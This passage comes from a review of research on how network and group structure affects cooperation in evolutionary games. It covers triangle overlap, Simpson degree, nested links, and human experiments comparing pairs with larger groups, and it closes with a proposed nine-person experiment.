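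Hubs should make it easier for cooperation to spread. Yet cooperation rarely took over, even when the best-connected 30 per cent of players, who hold about 60 per cent of link ends, all cooperated at the start. This strengthens the evidence that closed triangles limit spread.

### What else changes when trios are scattered

Scattering the trios also raises each player's number of partners from about four to about ten, which gives players new partners to copy as well as new games to play.

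Individual players' mix of games also differs between the two versions, although the averages are the same. Half the players in the triangle-grown network have two links. In the closed version, they play two pairwise games and one three-player game. At r = 2.82, the transition point for increasing returns in the closed version, contributing gains such a player 0.41 in each pair, or 0.82 in total, and loses at most 0.81 in the trio. Contributing therefore raises the player's total payoff whatever anyone else does. In the scattered version, players with two links belong to three trios on average and can lose up to 2.44 in them. Small groups may survive in the closed version partly because many players belong to few trios.

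Rao and Huang also started from the closed version and moved a share of the trios to random players, again with increasing returns. When they moved 5 per cent, the final states remained broadly spread. At 10 per cent the states began to gather near the two extremes, and at 20 per cent the two-peaked pattern was clear.

Moving 20 per cent of the trios raises the average number of partners only from about 4 to 5.2, and the average number of trios for players with two links from one to about 1.4. Both changes are small, so the main cause is probably that the moved trios connect distant parts of the network. But players both earn payoffs and copy each other through those trios, and the test cannot show which of the two matters. Letting players earn from scattered trios but copy only along links would separate the two effects. A better scattered version would also keep each player's number of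 trios fixed, as in a swapping method used by Guo, Meng and Li.

### Overlap and the number of effective partners

In calculations for weak selection, overlap lowers the threshold for cooperation in linear public goods games, which seems to contradict the simulations. Wang and colleagues take a player and any two of its groups, and calculate the fraction of one group's members who also belong to the other. Their overlap index is the average of this fraction. For trios, the index is 1/3 when two groups never share more than one player, and it would be 1 if the groups had identical members.

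*Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* compares three hypergraphs in which every player belongs to three trios. For large populations, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for the multiplication factor R:

| Overlap index | Death-birth | Group mutual comparison | Pair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 13/27 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 3 |
| 5/9 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 3 |

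Overlap makes players meet the same people repeatedly instead of meeting new ones. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* attributes the lower thresholds to more frequent interactions, but nobody interacts more in total, because every player in the table belongs to the same number of groups of the same size.

The Simpson degree, κ, measures this concentration. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) defines it by picking one of a player's partners at random twice, with a higher chance for partners the player interacts with more. κ is 1 divided by the probability of picking the same partner both times. If Ana divides her time equally among four people, this probability is 1/4 and κ is 4. If she spends 70 per cent of her time with Ben and 10 per cent with each of the other three, the probability is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 and κ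 is 1.9, so she effectively has about two partners.

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating partner than the defector it competes with. This extra partner accounts for a larger share of a player's interactions when the player has fewer effective partners (κ). In a large population whose players all divide their time in the same way, selection therefore favours cooperation in donation games when b/c exceeds κ. For N players, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives the exact critical ratio as (N − 2)/(N/κ − 2).

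Having many neighbours need not make cooperation hard if players spend little time interacting with most of them. Allen and colleagues built a network of 30 players with 5.6 neighbours on average, and weighted the links so that every player spent the same total time interacting. The network affected cooperation as if each player had only about 2.5 neighbours.

### Four arrangements on a ring

Guo, Meng and Li studied 100 players on a ring, each belonging to four groups of four. In the most compact arrangement, the first group contains players 1, 2, 3 and 4, the next contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so on around the ring. The other arrangements start from more widely spaced groups. The fourth column below lists the thresholds from their formula, and the last column lists the thresholds for donation games in which two players play once for every group they share.

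| Players in the first group | Distinct partners | Simpson degree | Critical b/c in groups | Critical b/c in donation games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 5.14 | 2.61 | 5.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 7.2 | 2.93 | 8.2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 10 | 9 | 3.13 | 10.8 |
| 1, 2, 5, 10 | 12 | 12 | 3.35 | 15.5 |

The compact arrangement is best for cooperation in both group games and donation games. When the returned share is taken into account, the two columns agree exactly, so overlap helps the joint game no more than it helps repeated pairwise games.

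Guo, Meng and Li then randomly swapped between 5 and 50 per cent of group memberships, keeping the size of each group and each player's number of groups the same. They calculated the threshold for 100 hypergraphs at each level of swapping. As more memberships were swapped, the number of distinct partners per player moved towards about 11.5 in all four arrangements. Players gained partners in the three overlapping arrangements. In the fourth, where no two groups had originally shared more than one player, swapping created a few overlaps and slightly lowered the threshold. Across all the hypergraphs, the threshold rose with the average Simpson degree.

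### Separating overlap from fewer partners

Overlap on the ring gives players fewer distinct partners and makes them meet some partners more often than others. Both effects lower the Simpson degree, and a simpler ring of trios shows how much each contributes.

Suppose every three consecutive players on a long ring form a trio. Ana belongs to three trios but has only four distinct partners. She shares two trios with each player next to her and one with each player two places away. Her Simpson degree is 3.6 and the threshold for R is 1.93, as in the last row of the table for trios. Two comparisons separate the effects:

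| Trios per player | Overlap between trios | Distinct partners | Simpson degree | Threshold for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none beyond one player | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | none beyond one player | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | consecutive trios on a ring | 4 | 3.6 | 1.93 |

When each player has three trios, overlap lowers the threshold by 0.32. Most of this reduction comes from having fewer partners, since going from six partners to four without any overlap lowers the threshold by 0.25. The remaining 0.07 comes from meeting some partners more often than others.

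On the same ring, filled triangles also favor cooperation slightly more than triangles of links do. If each link carries one donation game, everyone has four equal partners and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 4. If every triangle is filled, the game is equivalent to donation games with a critical ratio of 3.6, because players interact more with the people next to them and are also more likely to copy them. Pairwise games would have the same ratio of 3.6 if adjacent players met and copied each other twice as often as players two places apart.

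A similar effect may help explain why *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* finds that death-birth copying helps cooperation more through groups than along links. When players copy along links, all neighbours are equally available to copy, while copying through groups favours neighbours who share more groups with the player. The paper reports the largest differences where groups are large and overlap strongly.

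### Why the simulations need not agree with the formulas

Overlap does not affect the thresholds under pair comparison. When a cooperator and a defector share more groups, they compare payoffs more often, and more of the cooperator's contributions also go to the defector. This offsets the advantage that overlap gives under death-birth updating. Allen and colleagues found a similar result for donation games under birth-death updating, in which players reproduce in proportion to payoff and their offspring replace a neighbour. Helping a neighbour then makes that neighbour more likely to replace the helper, and no network structure favours cooperation if all players spend the same total time interacting.

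Rao and Huang use a form of pair comparison, so the lower thresholds under death-birth updating need not hold in their simulations. The simple formulas also do not cover the hubs, nonlinear three-player games and profitable pairwise games in those simulations. The slightly higher threshold they find with closed triangles therefore does not contradict the weak-selection results.

The formulas also apply to a single initial cooperator, while the transition points apply to populations that start with many. In the seeding experiment, closed triangles helped small groups of cooperators survive, but cooperation rarely took over. Which arrangement of triangles favors cooperation therefore depends on how many players cooperate at the start and on whether success means surviving or taking over.

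### Links nested inside triangles

Filled triangles can also overlap with pairwise games. If Ana, Ben and Cleo share a garden and also trade favours in pairs, each of their pairwise games is nested inside the three-player game. Sadekar and colleagues varied the share of links nested this way, and let players cooperate in one kind of game while defecting in the other.

Each of the 1,500 players has four links and belongs to two trios. The pairwise game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. The corresponding payoffs in trios are twice as large, so one trio gives a player the same payoff as two pairs when everyone makes the same choice. The gain from cooperating when one of the other two players cooperates, G − W, ranges from −0.3 to 1.4. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other two do only when G − W is negative.

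A player compares their total payoff from both kinds of game with that of a random partner. When updating their behaviour in pairs, the player usually copies how the partner behaves in pairs, but with some probability copies how the partner behaves in trios. Likewise, a player updating their behaviour in trios can copy how the partner behaves in pairs. Half the players cooperate in each kind of game at the start, and the results are averages over 400 runs.

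Without copying between the two kinds of game, everyone cooperates in trios and defects in pairs when G − W is at least 0.4, so overall cooperation is about 50 per cent. A little copying between the games often reduces cooperation. With G − W = 0.5, overall cooperation can fall to about 10 per cent as defection spreads from pairs to trios.

More frequent copying between games can reverse this, particularly when links are nested. With G − W = 0.1, the results depend on how often players copy across games:

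| Probability of copying across games | Effect of nesting more links |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | none; cooperation stays low |
| 0.6 | cooperation rises once more than about 70 per cent of links are nested |
| 0.9 | cooperation rises almost throughout and is complete above about 90 per cent |

When G − W is 0.5 and the probability of copying across games exceeds 0.8, nesting about half the links is enough for full cooperation. Very high nesting can also sustain some cooperation when defecting always yields a higher payoff. In that case, when the probability of copying across games is 0.7, usually only 10 to 20 per cent of the population cooperates.

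Sadekar and colleagues attribute the benefit of nesting to peer effects among people who meet repeatedly, but their model allows a more specific explanation. Suppose Ben sees Ana doing well and starts cooperating in his pairwise games, copying what she does in the garden. Ana benefits directly only if she and Ben also play as a pair, which full nesting guarantees. Without nesting, Ben's new cooperation benefits other people.

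Nesting also reduces the number of distinct partners from eight to four. Sadekar and colleagues keep the trios in place and rewire the links, whereas Rao and Huang keep the links and move the trios, but both change how many people each player can copy. Fewer partners alone probably don't explain the benefit of nesting, because nesting has little effect when players rarely copy across games, even though the number of partners falls just as much. A fully nested network with eight links and four trios per player would test this directly, because each player would again have eight partners. Averaging payoffs over games would keep the extra games from also strengthening selection.

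The largest effects of nesting also require players to learn in an unusual way. When the probability of copying across games exceeds one half, a player is more likely to base their behaviour in pairs on a partner's behaviour in trios than on that partner's behaviour in pairs.

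## Experiments with people in pairs and in larger groups

In most of the models, players learn by copying neighbours who earn more. Experiments with people can test this assumption and show whether people with the same incentives cooperate less in trios than in pairs.

### Students on two networks

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 Spanish high-school students play a repeated game online. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network with hubs, where each player had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a student either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. Dividing these payoffs by the 7 units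 for mutual cooperation gives T = 1.43 and S = 0.

On both networks, cooperation started at about 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 and settled at around 30. The hubs made no difference, although many copying models predict that they strongly favour cooperation. In those models, hubs help mainly when players compare total payoffs. The students saw each neighbour's earnings adjusted for that neighbour's number of links, so that they could not guess the number. Even students who copied the highest earner would therefore not have seen a hub's larger total.

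The students' individual choices are stronger evidence against copying. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest difference in earnings per link that a student saw between cooperation and defection did not predict the student's next choice. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujic, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) examined three experiments on lattices and found no significant evidence that people imitate the best-paid neighbour or, as the Fermi rule assumes, compare payoffs with one neighbour at a time.

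The students then played 59 more rounds with new neighbours each time. Cooperation was low from the start, but the students had just played 51 rounds on the fixed network, so either their experience or the reshuffling could explain this. The comparison between the lattice and the network with hubs doesn't have this problem, but it rests on only one network of each kind, and students on the same network influence one another.

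Other experiments may have found the opposite. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) cites one titled *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. The Spanish result is therefore best read as a finding about one set of payoffs on two networks, neither of which was designed to test the effect of triangles.

### Responding to what neighbours did

The students' own choices in the previous round, together with how many of their neighbours had cooperated in that round, predicted what they did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when many neighbours had. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

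Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built a model from the behaviour in an earlier lattice experiment. Its moody players cooperate with these probabilities:

| Neighbours who cooperated last round | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 69% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

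If everyone in a well-mixed population followed this rule, cooperation would settle at about 21 per cent. Full cooperation would last only until somebody defected. The model also includes people who nearly always cooperate and people who nearly always defect. In simulations with 10,000 players, the level of cooperation depended on the mix of these types but was the same in a well-mixed population as on a lattice, a random network or a network with hubs. The network mainly affected how much each player earned.

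The same rule implies that filling a triangle would change nothing by itself. If Ana responds only to how many of her neighbours cooperated, she will behave the same way whether she plays with Ben and Cleo in a group or in pairs. Filling the triangle could still matter if the new payoffs changed the probabilities in the table, but Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues had no way to link the probabilities to payoffs.

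Moody behaviour also appears outside lattices. The same paper reports that experiments by Grujić, Eke and colleagues with repeated multiplayer dilemmas, *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* (2012), also found that a player's last choice affects their next one. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) notes that people in public goods experiments often contribute more when others do, though many others contribute nothing. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore suspect that networks would not help cooperation in public goods games either, but they did not test this.

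It is less certain that the moody rule is the right description. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from the two Spanish networks with a model in which people weigh self-interest against conformity. The experiments are also short compared with the simulations. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on an earlier lattice experiment, attributes the lack of cooperation there to people trying out different choices, and limits this conclusion to the time spans a laboratory can cover.

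These findings weaken the case for applying the models' thresholds to people, since the thresholds are based on the assumption that successful strategies spread by copying. They matter less for biology, where successful organisms can leave more offspring without anyone comparing payoffs. They also don't settle whether people copy members of more successful groups, the rule under which linear trios had their clearest advantage over pairs.

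### From two players to nine

*Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine people without a network. A typical session had 24 participants, who formed one group of each size and played 21 games, changing groups after each one. A game lasted 60 seconds on average and ended at a random time. Players could switch between cooperation and defection at any time. They saw what share of their group was cooperating, so in groups of three or more they could not always tell who had defected.

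Each player's payoff was the average of what they would have earned in a two-player game with each of the other group members. The group game was therefore additive, and a trio had the same payoffs as three pairwise games at half the stakes if each player made one choice for both partners. So nonlinear payoffs cannot explain any difference between the pairs and the trios in this experiment.

Players cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs, and the rate fell steadily with group size to 13 per cent in groups of nine. But trios behaved more like pairs than like larger groups. Pairs and trios often reached full cooperation, while larger groups rarely or never did. Players in pairs and trios also learned to cooperate. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in trios, but there was no such rise in groups of four or more.

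Within a game, cooperation in trios fell at first and then recovered to the level in pairs. The recovery began at about 50 seconds, when many games had ended. Of 63 groups of each size, only 24 were still playing after a minute and 15 after a minute and a half, so the evidence for the late recovery comes from few trios.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Cooperating at first earns a player more in the long run than defecting only if everyone else also cooperates at first. If each of the others does so with probability one half, the chance that they all do is 1/2 in a pair, 1/4 in a trio and 1/256 in a group of nine.

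Their formula gives the lowest probability, for each other player, at which a player does better by starting with cooperation. It assumes players can react within a tenth of a second. The last column repeats the calculation for a more realistic reaction time of one second. Both columns use the payoffs of their basic game, a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.

| Group size | Reaction in 0.1 seconds | Reaction in 1 second |
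|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

This resembles the critical mass in the nonlinear models, but it concerns what players expect of one another and arises even with additive payoffs. It also depends on each player making one choice for the whole group. If Ana could treat Ben and Cleo separately, she could stop cooperating with Ben and continue with Cleo, and the figures for pairs would apply to her game with each of them. With a single choice, she can punish Ben only by hurting Cleo too. People can therefore behave differently in two games with identical payoffs, although the games are equivalent in the copying models with one strategy per player.

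The players did respond to their own incentives. They cooperated less when Martínez-Martínez and Normann raised either the temptation to defect or the loss from cooperating alone. With the higher temptation, the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because even pairs cooperated less. People can therefore ignore their neighbours' earnings, as the Spanish students did, and still care about their own.

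In another set of sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less than players who could choose only full cooperation or none, and almost no groups reached full cooperation. Most models of the public goods game allow only full contributions or none, so this result is another reason to be careful when applying them to people who can choose how much to give.

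Martínez-Martínez and Normann also discuss an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues with groups of two, four and ten. A player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated, so the game was not additive. Larger groups again cooperated less, and letting players communicate helped them coordinate. The experiment had no groups of three, so it doesn't show how a nonlinear payoff affects cooperation when a group grows from two players to three.

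In theory, cooperation need not be harder to sustain in larger groups if players keep changing partners. Duffy and Xie (2015), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, consider a fixed population that is randomly divided into new groups each round. Players start by cooperating, and anyone who sees a defection defects from then on. If players are patient enough, this threat sustains cooperation more easily as groups approach the size of the whole population. This is probably because more people see each defection in a larger group, so the punishment reaches the defector sooner.

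### Group size and the return on a contribution

In a linear public goods game with group size g and multiplication factor R, a contributor gets back R/g of each unit they contribute. Changing g must therefore change R, R/g or both, so no experiment can vary group size alone.

A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters when people play repeatedly. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody stops, after which nobody contributes again. Contributing then pays only if the chance of another round is high enough:

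| What stays fixed | Lowest chance of another round, pairs | Lowest chance of another round, trios |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1.5 | 33% | 50% |
| R/g = 0.6 | 67% | 33% |
| Payoffs in the basic game of Martínez-Martínez and Normann | 50% | 50% |

Cooperation is harder to sustain in trios than in pairs in the first row, where contributors recover less, and easier in the second, where each contribution helps more people. Martínez-Martínez and Normann chose their payoffs to remove this difference, so their experiment compares pairs and trios better than an ordinary public goods game would.

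Their survey of earlier work includes an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues that varied both group size and R/g. Groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high. So a larger group size can raise or lower contributions even when each contributor recovers the same share. Diederich and colleagues had 1,110 people play in groups of 10, 40 or 100, and larger groups contributed more. Most of these public goods experiments had a known last round, so the percentages in the table do not strictly apply to them. They also mostly compare groups of four or more, so they provide little evidence about the effect of replacing three pairwise games with one joint game.

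### Testing filled triangles with people

None of the experiments above keeps the network the same and changes only whether three connected people play one joint game or separate games in pairs. *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour* (2025), a review by Battiston and colleagues, draws on data about scientific collaborations and contact networks to argue that group structure reveals mechanisms of cooperation that models of pairs miss. It describes behavioural experiments as one of the new directions for research. Records of who meets in groups can show where people might play joint games, but not whether they would cooperate less if they played the same games in pairs.

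A suitable experiment could use small networks of nine people arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each row and column forming a triangle. Everyone would have the same four neighbours and belong to the same two triangles in each of four versions:

| Version | Choices per player each round | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | four, one for each neighbour | donation games with a benefit of 2/3 and a cost of 1/6 |
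| Tied pairs | one for all neighbours | the same donation games |
| Linear trios | one for both trios | public goods game with R = 2 and a contribution of 1 |
| Threshold trios | one for both trios | each member gets 4/3 if at least two contribute; contributing costs 1/3 |

Comparing separate pairs with tied pairs would show what people lose when they cannot treat neighbours individually. Tied pairs and linear trios have identical payoffs, so any difference in behaviour would come from how people see the game. Threshold trios differ from linear trios only in what a player gets when exactly one of the other two contributes. Comparing these trios would isolate the effect of a payoff that pairwise games cannot produce.

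In a well-mixed copying model, cooperation dies out in the linear trios but settles at about 85 per cent in the threshold trios if more than about 15 per cent cooperate at the start. People might also reach a high level of cooperation without copying anyone, because a player in a threshold trio earns more by contributing whenever exactly one of the other two contributes. An experiment could tell these explanations apart by showing participants their neighbours' choices in every network but their neighbours' earnings in only half of them.

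With 20 networks for each version and each way of displaying earnings, the experiment would need 1,440 people, not many more than took part in Spain. It would provide 20 independent observations per condition instead of one. Testing the effects of hubs or distant connections would need a separate experiment, because these networks are too small. The participants should also not all be students, since *Social Physics* (2026) warns that, given the cross-cultural evidence, students recruited for convenience do not represent people in general well.
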